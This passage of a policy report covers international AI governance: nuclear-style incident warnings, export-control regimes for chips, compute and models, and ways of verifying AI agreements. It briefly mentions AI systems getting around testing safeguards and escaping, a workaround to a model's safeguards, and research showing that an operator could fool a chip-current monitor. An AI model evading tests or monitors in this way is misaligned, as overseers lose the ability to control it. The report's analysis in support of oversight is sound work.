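States have negotiated a warning system quickly before, after the Soviet Union at first kept quiet about the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden found radioactive contamination that had not come from their own reactors, and the Soviet Union acknowledged the accident that evening. Government experts met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A special session of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted it on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and it took effect a month later.

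Several things made this speed possible. The IAEA already existed and had published voluntary guidelines on the subject in 1985, which the experts could build on. The convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force. Its obligations were also light, since a state had to tell others about an accident but did not have to close a reactor or admit inspectors. The Soviet Union signed the convention on the first day.

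Under the convention, a state must notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, if an accident at a listed type of facility causes, or may cause, a release across borders that could matter for another state's radiological safety. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and supply further information as it becomes available. The IAEA passes this information on. Every member names a contact point that is always available.

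| Element | US–China channel | OECD template | California's SB 53 | 1986 convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | None published | Harm from the development, use or malfunction of AI | Four types of critical safety incident | Actual or likely release from a listed facility or activity |
| Severity trigger | "Serious" incidents, in Bessent's words | Left to those who adopt it | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic risk | Possible safety significance for another state |
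| Contact point | None published | Left to those who adopt it | State emergency office | National contacts and an IAEA desk, always available |
| Time limit | None published | Left to those who adopt it | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | "Forthwith" |
| Protection | None published | Left to those who adopt it | Exempt from public records requests | Sender may mark information as confidential |
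| Response | None published | None | None involving foreign governments | Consultation, with emergency help under a second convention |

The convention depends on states reporting their own accidents honestly. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied responsibility and no state ever reported an accident. Neighbouring countries could at least measure the cloud, whereas an AI agent may leave no trace that a foreign government would recognise, and sometimes only the developer knows that it has escaped. National reporting laws are therefore more important for AI than they were for reactors. The convention also makes notification voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons, and an AI agreement would probably need a similar exception for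 military systems.

### A scheme for every UN member

Yoshua Bengio has proposed a warning scheme that would cover the whole UN. There is plenty of interest. By the UN's count, 128 of 194 speakers raised AI in the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. The 1986 convention is a reasonable model for the text, but the UN lacks an AI counterpart to the IAEA, with technical staff on duty at night. Neither the Global Dialogue nor the Scientific Panel could fill that role. The International Telecommunication Union might be able to host a small alert desk, but it would need money and people who understand frontier models.

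A UN desk should receive only some of the information about an incident. It could send all members a short notice of which systems are at risk and how to protect them, while whoever reports the incident gives the technical details only to the affected countries and to those repairing the flaw. Even so, the United States would probably refuse to report American incidents to the desk.

Victims can report too, which weakens that objection. The first public evidence abroad of the Chernobyl accident came from Sweden, which had no power over Soviet reactors. Australia did not need American permission to announce what had happened to its health statistics, and with a UN desk it could have sent the technical signs of the intrusion to every other health ministry as soon as it had them. Governments could start such a scheme with reports from victims alone and invite the countries where developers are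 based to join later. The scheme would still miss incidents that victims had not noticed, and other governments would depend on the developer and its home government to report those.

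## Restricting supply: export-control groups as a model

A warning comes after a model has escaped or somebody has misused it. Governments can also try to keep a dangerous technology away from likely misusers. They have long done this for weapons through supplier regimes, which are groups of states that control a dangerous technology and coordinate their export rules. Four such regimes exist, and none is based on a treaty. The same method could work for some inputs to frontier AI, particularly chips, but it works badly for anything people can download.

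### How a supplier regime works

Members first agree on a control list, which describes each item in enough technical detail for an exporter or customs officer to recognise it. Each government then writes the list into its own law and requires companies to get a licence before they export anything on it. National officials decide on each application. If they refuse one, they notify the other members, who should not approve the same sale without consulting them.

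Suppose a German company wants to sell a precision machine tool to a laboratory with links to a secret weapons programme. If Germany refuses the licence and tells nobody, the laboratory can buy a similar tool from Japan, and Germany has lost the sale without preventing anything. Notifying the group's other members of a refusal is meant to prevent this. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, calls this arrangement a "no undercut policy".

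Export-control groups' rules are politically but not legally binding, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and members adopt and change them by consensus. This keeps a regime cheap and easy to set up. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has 48 members but no secretariat or general budget. Japan distributes its documents, the United States runs its information system and Germany hosts its website (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). Governments could start an AI version without waiting for ratification, but they would have no formal means of punishing a member that ignored the control list.

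### From India's nuclear test to India's waiver

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The next year Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London. In 1978 they and several other governments published guidelines with a "trigger list" of goods made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment equipment. Selling one of these goods triggers a requirement for IAEA inspections in the buyer's country.

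The group was then inactive until 1991. Around that time, governments learned that Iraq had been using ordinary imported industrial equipment to make goods on the trigger list. In 1992 members added a second list for dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and other uses, and began telling each other when they refused to export them. They also agreed to sell trigger-list goods to a country without nuclear weapons only if it accepted inspections of all its nuclear activities. In 2004 they added a "catch-all" rule, which lets a government block the export of an unlisted item if it may be intended for a weapons programme.

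Members usually tightened the rules only after somebody had exploited a gap, and they took four years after India's nuclear test to publish any guidelines. Frontier developers release new models every few months. An AI regime's list of controlled items would always be somewhat out of date, so the regime would need a catch-all rule from the start.

The 1992 condition shut India out of most nuclear trade because India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its military facilities closed to inspectors. The United States wanted to trade with India anyway, and in September 2008 the NSG agreed to an exemption. In return, India pledged to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to the IAEA and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

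The deal brought more Indian reactors under inspection and committed India to the group's export rules. But it also let India, whose nuclear test had led to the NSG's creation, import nuclear technology while keeping its weapons, and Pakistan has never received the same terms. An AI club would come under similar pressure whenever a leading member wanted a restricted country as a customer or an ally.

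### The four regimes compared

| Regime | Founded | Size | China | Russia | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 governments | Member since 2004 | Founding member, as the Soviet Union | Made inspections a condition of most nuclear sales, but missed Iraq's dual-use purchases |
| Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons) | 1985 | 42 countries and the EU | Outside | Outside | Extended its lists from chemical ingredients to biological agents and equipment |
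| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 countries | Outside, but has promised to follow the original guidelines | Member since 1995 | Slowed some missile programmes, but did not stop those of North Korea and Iran |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and dual-use goods) | 1996 | 42 countries | Outside | Founding member | Has lists that many non-members copy, but is slow to update them |

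The Australia Group may be the most useful of the four against AI-assisted terrorism. A novice with good instructions from a model still needs a pathogen and the equipment to grow it, and the group's members can tighten controls on both without agreeing on anything about AI.

### Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement would be the natural place to control AI chips, because its lists already cover goods with both civilian and military uses. It replaced CoCom, the Western club that restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. In April 1993 the American and Russian presidents agreed to work on removing barriers to Russia's access to high technology, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. The 17 CoCom members began designing the new group that November, and Russia later joined it.

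Russia's seat in the Wassenaar Arrangement became a serious problem after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Most members regard the invasion as a breach of the arrangement's principles, according to Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls*. Russia can still block any new entry on the lists. The other members have no procedure for expelling it, and creating one would need Russia's vote, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. The arrangement was already slow. It holds one plenary a year, and adding a technology can take up to three years.

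In 2024 many members adopted export controls outside the arrangement. France introduced national controls on quantum computers and advanced semiconductors in February, and Britain, Canada, Italy, the Netherlands and Japan introduced or expanded similar controls by September. That month the United States created a licence exception that let American companies export 24 technologies to countries with equivalent controls without an individual licence. Eleven countries qualified for at least some of the technologies. The exception gave other governments a commercial reason to copy the American rules.

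CSIS describes this system of exceptions as a de facto multilateral regime. It is faster than Wassenaar, but the national lists differ. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice president of the European Commission, warned that goods controlled in one EU country could move freely to another and leave Europe from there. The United States also decides which countries qualify, so its partners have less influence than they would in a group that works by consensus.

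An AI supplier regime that includes China could run into the same trouble as Wassenaar. A war over Taiwan, for example, could paralyse it even if both sides still wanted to keep dangerous models from terrorists. The founders could reduce that danger by letting a large majority add items to the control list, while leaving objectors free not to apply them.

### Chips and chip-making machines

The NSG puts an item on its dual-use list only if it is both "significant" and "controllable". Advanced AI chips meet both criteria because frontier developers cannot do without them and few companies can make them. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes ASML's lithography machines as a bottleneck in the whole supply chain. Together, the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could control most of the world's supply of the most advanced chips.

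The United States already does much of this by itself. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China since October 2022. Under its foreign direct product rule, it also claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology, which can include chips made in Taiwan. CSIS expects the United States to fall back on such "long-arm" measures if its partners do not adopt equivalent controls. American pressure can replace some of the consent that a supplier regime normally needs, but allies have less reason to enforce rules they did not help write.

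Smugglers exploit weak enforcement elsewhere. CSIS counts fewer than 40 countries willing to enforce strict export controls and nearly 150 in a "grey zone" with weak oversight. A buyer can set up a company in one of these grey-zone countries, import the chips legally and send them on. Some gaps don't require smuggling. In June 2026 American senators from both parties urged the Commerce Department to stop Chinese companies from ordering advanced chips through their overseas subsidiaries, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). A chip regime would therefore need the main transit countries as members, even if they make no chips. The NSG already considers a country's ability to supply goods in transit when deciding whether to admit it.

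Smuggling weakens chip controls but does not make them useless, because a few hundred smuggled chips are not enough to train a frontier model. China's own chip industry is the greater long-term threat to the controls. WYSU's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) notes that American restrictions have spurred China to develop its own technology. China's incentive to do so grows as the controls keep more chips out.

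### Rented computing power

A company that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them. If a developer in Shanghai trains a model in a Malaysian data centre, no chip enters China. A supplier regime could close this gap by treating large rentals as exports. Cloud companies would have to verify who their customers are and get a licence before running a job above a certain size for a restricted customer.

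Rented computing power is in some ways easier to control than chips. A few companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and they can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a seller cannot recall a chip. But a customer can hide behind a front company or divide a job among several providers. A limit on job size would also miss small jobs, such as removing the safeguards from an open model, which takes far less computing power than training it.

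### Model weights

The weights of a closed model are significant, but they are harder to control than chips because they are a computer file. A thief needs only one copy, so an export licence does little unless the developer also has good security. The Biden administration briefly put model weights on the American control list under its AI Diffusion Rule, as the legal publication Lawfare notes, but President Trump rescinded the rule after he returned to office.

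Published weights aren't controllable, because once anyone can download a model, no exporter needs a licence. The NSG's technical experts discuss a similar problem when nuclear-related goods spread, and may propose dropping controls on goods that have become too widely available, according to *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a briefing from VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna.

On narrow cyber tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 was about four months behind a closed American one. If that gap is typical, a club that controlled closed models but did not include China could delay the spread of such abilities by a few months. Software companies could use that time to repair flaws, but the delay would be much shorter than nuclear controls can achieve.

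### Hosted access and the June 2026 order

Most people use closed models through hosted access, in which the model stays on the developer's computers and users send it prompts over the internet. Hosted access is the easiest input to restrict, because the developer can block a user immediately and the user has no copy of the model.

The US government showed how quickly a state can restrict the supply of AI models on 12 June 2026. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order included foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to ensure it complied.

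The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Just Security, another legal publication, called the breadth of the order unprecedented, since these letters usually concern particular buyers.

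It is unclear whether export law covers hosted access to a model. A question raised in the Harvard Law Review is whether a developer has "exported" anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department applied rules about transferring technology to the use of a model. Before a supplier regime could control hosted access, each member would need a law that clearly covers it.

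The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration, which revealed a few minor, already known software flaws, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same level of ability. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. But if it was right, a foreign attacker could have switched to OpenAI's model, much as the laboratory in the German example could have bought its tool from Japan. A control list that described a dangerous ability would have covered both companies.

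The department eased the order in stages. In late June it let a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. It then withdrew all the controls after evaluating what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "diversion risks" (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by 1 July.

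Customers in allied countries lost access along with everyone else. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argued that the order signaled to other countries that they should not build their future on American AI. Days later, G7 leaders in Évian discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that could give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models, according to The AI Track's *G7 AI Talks Put U.S. Model Access and China in Focus*. The scheme would make access more predictable for allies, but it would amount to a supplier regime only if other countries with frontier developers also restricted access to their models.

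### China considers limits of its own

China may be moving in that direction. In July 2026 Reuters reported that its Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the talks covered closed and open models, including some unreleased ones, and penalties for leaking or stealing the technology. These reports do not show that China has adopted any limits. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing wants a power similar to Washington's over models such as Mythos.

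Limits on open models could undermine China's offer of free models to poorer countries, as Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* observes. About ten days after that report, Xi was promoting open-source AI in Shanghai. But if China did stop publishing its most dangerous weights, it would remove the biggest obstacle to controlling models. The two countries with most of the frontier developers would then both have export controls on models and could start to compare their control lists.

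### A club with and without China

Shares of computing power give a rough measure of how much a club could cover. In Pilz and colleagues' sample, a club of every country except China would cover 85% of computing power, with 75% in the United States and 10% in other countries. The same club would cover 72 of the 107 notable models of 2025, or 67%, with 59 from the United States and 13 from other countries.

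| Members of the club | Computing power covered | Notable models covered |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 75% | 55% |
| Every country except China | 85% | 67% |
| The United States and China alone | 90% | 88% |
| Every country except the United States | 25% | 45% |

A club of everyone but China would cover 85% of computing power, so China seems to matter little by that measure, and Epoch AI's newer figures would make its share even smaller. But the same club would miss a third of the models.

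Neither column suits every input. The first shows where computers are, but a chip regime depends on who makes the chips. Such a regime would include nearly all the makers of the most advanced chips even without China, so 85% understates how much it could restrict. The same figure is far too high for open models, because one developer outside the club can supply the whole world.

Percentages can also be misleading, because a dangerous model needs an absolute amount of computing power, not a share of the world's total. A club can cover most of the world's computers and still leave a rival enough to build such a model. If one training run took 1% of the world's capacity, a country with 15% could do 15 at once. More efficient training methods would raise that number.

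### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Britain, India and the United Arab Emirates. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Quartz (2026) counts 35 members, but that seems to be the number of governments that signed a separate AI statement at the June summit, which Tanner and colleagues describe.

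Pax Silica resembles a supplier regime but lacks its main parts. The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* contains no control list and no system for reporting refusals. Its signatories recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies to protect sensitive technologies", so each country keeps its own rules. They give more attention to investment, unfair pricing and dependence on unreliable suppliers, and the text does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) stresses resilient supply chains and business opportunities as the EU's reasons for signing. The June statement on AI commits its signatories to favour growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

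On 15 November 2026 ten members moved somewhat closer to export control by signing the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that they want to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. They proposed five working groups, including one on technology security and resilience, but did not settle how to carry out their commitments, according to *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). The ten are Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The Netherlands and Taiwan, which make the most important machines and chips, did not sign.

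The most practical project so far is the "Silicon Highway", a proposed system for verifying cargo that would begin in Panama. It would combine customs declarations with shipping records and use AI to flag suspicious shipments. If the pilot succeeds, the State Department wants to extend it to other Pax Silica countries, where it could make chip smuggling harder. The department offered up to $50 million, but Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had received the money or started work.

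### Advantage or safety

China objects that such clubs protect American dominance. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and argues that excluding China will raise costs and slow innovation. In Shanghai that July, Xi complained about the "overstretching" of national security. China has an interest in ending the controls, but American conduct lends the charge some support. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. A government that considered those sales a catastrophic risk would be unlikely to allow them for a share of the revenue.

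Keeping chips from a rival for advantage can also serve safety, because it may reduce the number of developers who can build a dangerous model. But the NSG applies its conditions to its own members, most of which import nuclear goods and must give the same assurances as outsiders. Pax Silica imposes no comparable conditions on American AI developers. A country can also gain access to nuclear goods by accepting inspections, while the chip controls give China no similar way to gain access to chips.

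Clubs may also provoke rival blocs. Klein and Patrick warn that states dissatisfied with an institution may create alternative bodies that undermine it, especially when they are strategic adversaries. WAICO could become such a body, although Kazakhstan has joined both sides. If restrictions helped to create a rival bloc with its own chips and models, that bloc would weaken the restrictions.

Defenders of supplier regimes can reply that the NSG included the Soviet Union from its first meeting, during the Cold War, and admitted China in 2004. Rival suppliers can belong to the same group as long as they fear the same outcome, and in 1975 neither superpower wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons.

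China's entry into the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 2004 is an encouraging precedent, but it has limits. China had by then belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty for 12 years, and AI has no such treaty to define what everyone is trying to prevent. After joining the NSG, China built more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that it had agreed to do so before it joined, and it has used the consensus rule to keep India out. Even so, the NSG is probably stronger with a major supplier applying most of its rules than it would be if that supplier had stayed out and applied none.

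The United States and China could most plausibly begin with a narrow regime that kept dangerous models from terrorists and criminals and set aside their dispute over chips. In May 2026, Bessent said talks with China would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, according to Quartz. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected the two sides to try to define a frontier model, and that definition could become the first entry on a control list.

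Notices of refusal could also work for hosted access. If Anthropic closed an account because its user was trying to make a pathogen, the US government could alert China, so that the user could not switch to a Chinese model. The two governments would have to agree on which details to share, since a notice might expose an innocent researcher or an intelligence source. The user could still download an open model, unless both countries had stopped their developers from publishing the weights of models that could help make a pathogen.

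## Checking compliance: proposals for an international AI body

A ban on publishing dangerous model weights would be fairly easy to check, because anyone can see what a company has published. Limits on what developers do inside their data centres would be much harder to check, and no international body has the access it would need. In September 2026 a group of leaders asked UN members to consider creating a body that could check compliance with such limits.

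### The Finnish-Norwegian call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. They pointed to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. The Call has three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
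- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore a new international institution. It would set standards, "enable verification" and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

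The third demand is cautious. The leaders ask UN members only to "explore" an institution, and "enable verification" could mean anything from international inspections to a handbook for national inspectors. The institution would need prompt test results from developers or their governments even to convene states when a model crosses a threshold, and no UN body can demand those results today.

The official list has signatories from 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. It names 22 leaders because two are Finnish and one is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) presumably counted the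 Commission as a country. The list stayed open, and Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported 26 countries by 25 September.

Neither the United States nor China had signed. The original 20 countries hold at most a tenth of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' sample, so they could not restrain frontier development by regulating their own companies. But the Netherlands has ASML, whose machines every maker of advanced chips needs. The group also includes countries from different political camps, since Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa are founding members of WAICO.

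Michael Kratsios replied for the United States two days after the launch, warning the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. Some American companies were more receptive. On 9 November, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed a declaration in Paris with seven other companies and the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Call and supports independent third-party evaluation. However, it leaves oversight to "competent national authorities", which companies can accept more easily than foreign inspectors.

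Two weeks later the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework within a year, with credible and independent oversight. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips, which would benefit countries without frontier developers. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

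### What there is to verify

An AI agreement could limit training, chips or the models that companies offer to the public. If it banned training runs above a certain size unless the developer had passed safety tests, inspectors would need to know what the chips in every large data centre were doing. They would also need to know how many chips each country had and where, since a government could do the forbidden training in an undeclared building. If the agreement required safeguards on deployed models, inspectors would have to confirm that the model customers were using was the one that had passed the tests. One check before release would not be enough, because a developer can change a deployed model with a software update.

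*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into declared and undeclared uses of computing power. Inspectors must confirm that a developer's declarations are true and that the declared work is allowed. They must then rule out secret work in both known and hidden data centres. The proposal covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. This would exempt universities and small companies, but it would miss small jobs such as stripping the safeguards from an open model.

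To make a training run checkable, a developer could declare which chips it used, for how long, and with what code and data, and keep copies of the model from different stages of training. Inspectors would pick a few stages at random and repeat them on computers that both sides trust. If they got the same results, the declaration would probably be true. They would then compare the total computing power that the declared work needed with what the data centre could have supplied. A large difference would mean that the chips had been idle or doing something else.

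Baker and colleagues warn that a government can comply with a technical rule without making anyone safer. If training methods improve, a developer can stay under a cap on computing power and still produce a model that helps novices make pathogens. An agency would therefore need the authority to lower the cap without a new treaty each time.

### Which methods exist

This table, based mainly on Baker and colleagues' assessment, shows that the methods that depend on people are closest to ready. The technical methods could give more certainty, but most still need years of development or have never been tested against someone determined to cheat.

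| Method | What it could reveal | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | The chips, data centres and training runs that a state admits to | Usable now, but needs other checks |
| Inspections of data centres | Missing or extra chips, broken seals | Usable now, with the host's consent |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Usable now, but depends on people willing to talk |
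| National intelligence, including satellites | Large undeclared sites | In use, but agencies may not want to show their evidence |
| Records kept by the chips | Which code and models the chips ran | Some security features exist, but a skilled state could probably get around them |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | Work that does not match the declaration | Research |
| Power and current sensors | Training disguised as permitted work | Research |

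Physical control can make up for some of the missing technology. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that states could probably verify many AI agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, given enough political will and some cooperation from the countries they monitor. For example, if inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, they can insist that the operator switch the chips off. This is reliable, but it could disrupt hospitals and banks that may be relying on the same chips. With better sensors, inspectors could let permitted work continue.

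Sensor research has made progress. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the current patterns of the two permitted uses, idling and running a finished model, and raised an alarm when the current looked different. Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training among permitted work, and the program detected them all, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

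The same experiment showed that an operator could cheat by tampering with the recording of permitted work on which the monitor depends. Inspectors would have to make that recording on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recordings that set the alarm level, the monitor completely missed one kind of disguised training and raised no alarms that would have warned the inspectors of the problem. They would therefore need to watch the operator closely while making the recording. The experiment also used a single chip and a very small model, whereas a frontier data centre has tens of thousands of chips and an operator backed by a government. Kimpson did not test an operator that adapts its disguises to the monitor.

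Other researchers want to monitor a whole data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would sit where a group of chips connects to the outside world and keep a fingerprint of all traffic in and out. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors could later ask the operator for some of the traffic and check it against the fingerprint. This could help with deployed models, because the operator would have to show that the approved model had produced the recorded answers. The design would also avoid the need for a processor that both rivals trust, which may be the hardest part to build.

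### Hidden chips

Monitoring a data centre cannot detect forbidden work done elsewhere. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and found that hidden chips were the weak point. New chips are easier to track. TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a registered data centre. But companies have already sold millions of chips without this tracking.

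The study uses Epoch AI's data to show how much is unknown about who owns frontier AI chips and where they are. Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them, but the data centres it had located housed only 15% of the total. It had looked only for large sites, so a government with inspectors and spies would find more. Even so, between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

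Satellites can reliably find a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, mainly by its cooling equipment. Below that size, a data centre starts to look like any other industrial building. A government with 100,000 hidden chips could spread them over a dozen such buildings, although it would then have to train one model across several sites, which is slower and harder. As training becomes more efficient, a government will need fewer chips to cheat, and inspectors will have more buildings to search.

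Human sources therefore matter as much as technical ones. A secret project to build a frontier model would need engineers, and any of them might reveal it. But an engineer who reported a secret government project to foreign inspectors could face prison for espionage, in the United States as well as in China. An agreement would have to protect these engineers explicitly, and even then many would not trust the protection.

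### The International Atomic Energy Agency as a model

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to spread peaceful nuclear technology and check that nobody used it to make weapons. It has its own treaty, the Statute, and is independent of the UN, though it reports to the General Assembly and the Security Council. Its double purpose appealed to poorer countries, which would get help with reactors and medicine in return for accepting inspectors. An AI agency could similarly offer computing time to countries that accept inspections.

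The Statute lets the agency inspect a state only if that state consents, normally through a safeguards agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges its members without nuclear weapons to conclude one covering all their nuclear material. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that states did not agree on the model text for these inspections until 13 years after the agency's founding.

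Under a safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find, and use seals, cameras and samples to detect tampering between visits. If the information is inadequate, the agency can ask for a special inspection. After Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors who visited only its declared sites, the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. But the protocol is voluntary, and as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, the most worrying states can decline it.

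Inspectors report a suspected breach to the director general, who passes it to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors. The Board decides by vote, and no member has a veto. If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports the case to the Security Council, the only body that can impose UN sanctions.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the agency's record in Iran and North Korea as evidence that this system can detect cheating. That is a fair reading, but both cases also show the system's limits. An Iranian exile group revealed Iran's secret enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, before inspectors had visited it. The Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006, three and a half years later, which is a very long time in frontier AI. In North Korea, inspectors found discrepancies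 in the government's account of its plutonium in 1992. The government refused a special inspection, eventually left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

### Where the likeness to AI breaks down

The biggest difference between nuclear and AI inspections is what inspectors can measure. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds no equivalent for AI capabilities. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount will be just as dangerous in ten years. Chips are the closest AI equivalent because inspectors can count them, but the number needed for a dangerous model falls as methods improve.

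Theft of model weights is also harder to detect than theft of plutonium. Inspectors can notice when plutonium is missing from a store, but copying weights leaves the original in place. An AI agency would be better at controlling who can train new models than at finding copies of existing ones.

The IAEA mostly inspects countries that do not have nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep theirs, and these states accept inspections only voluntarily, at civilian sites they offer. An AI agency modeled on the IAEA would inspect countries like Brazil but not companies like OpenAI and DeepSeek. To reduce catastrophic risk, it would have to concentrate on the United States and China. Arms control between the superpowers is the better comparison. The Soviet Union resisted on-site inspections for decades and accepted them on a large scale only in a 1987 missile treaty.

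Inspecting data centres would also be sensitive, because the same building may hold trade secrets, customers' files and military work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that inspectors look only at randomly chosen chips or racks in the largest data centres, to see whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring. This would appeal to the host because inspectors would learn little about the models themselves. But they would rely on monitoring devices that are mostly still in development.

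*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) asks supporters of an "IAEA for AI" to specify what inspectors would certify, what would trigger closer scrutiny, and how the response would escalate after a breach. One workable answer might be for inspectors to certify the number and use of chips at registered sites, and to carry out a special inspection if a site's electricity use doesn't match its declaration. The Call leaves these questions to the UN members it invites to explore the idea.

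### Certifying countries

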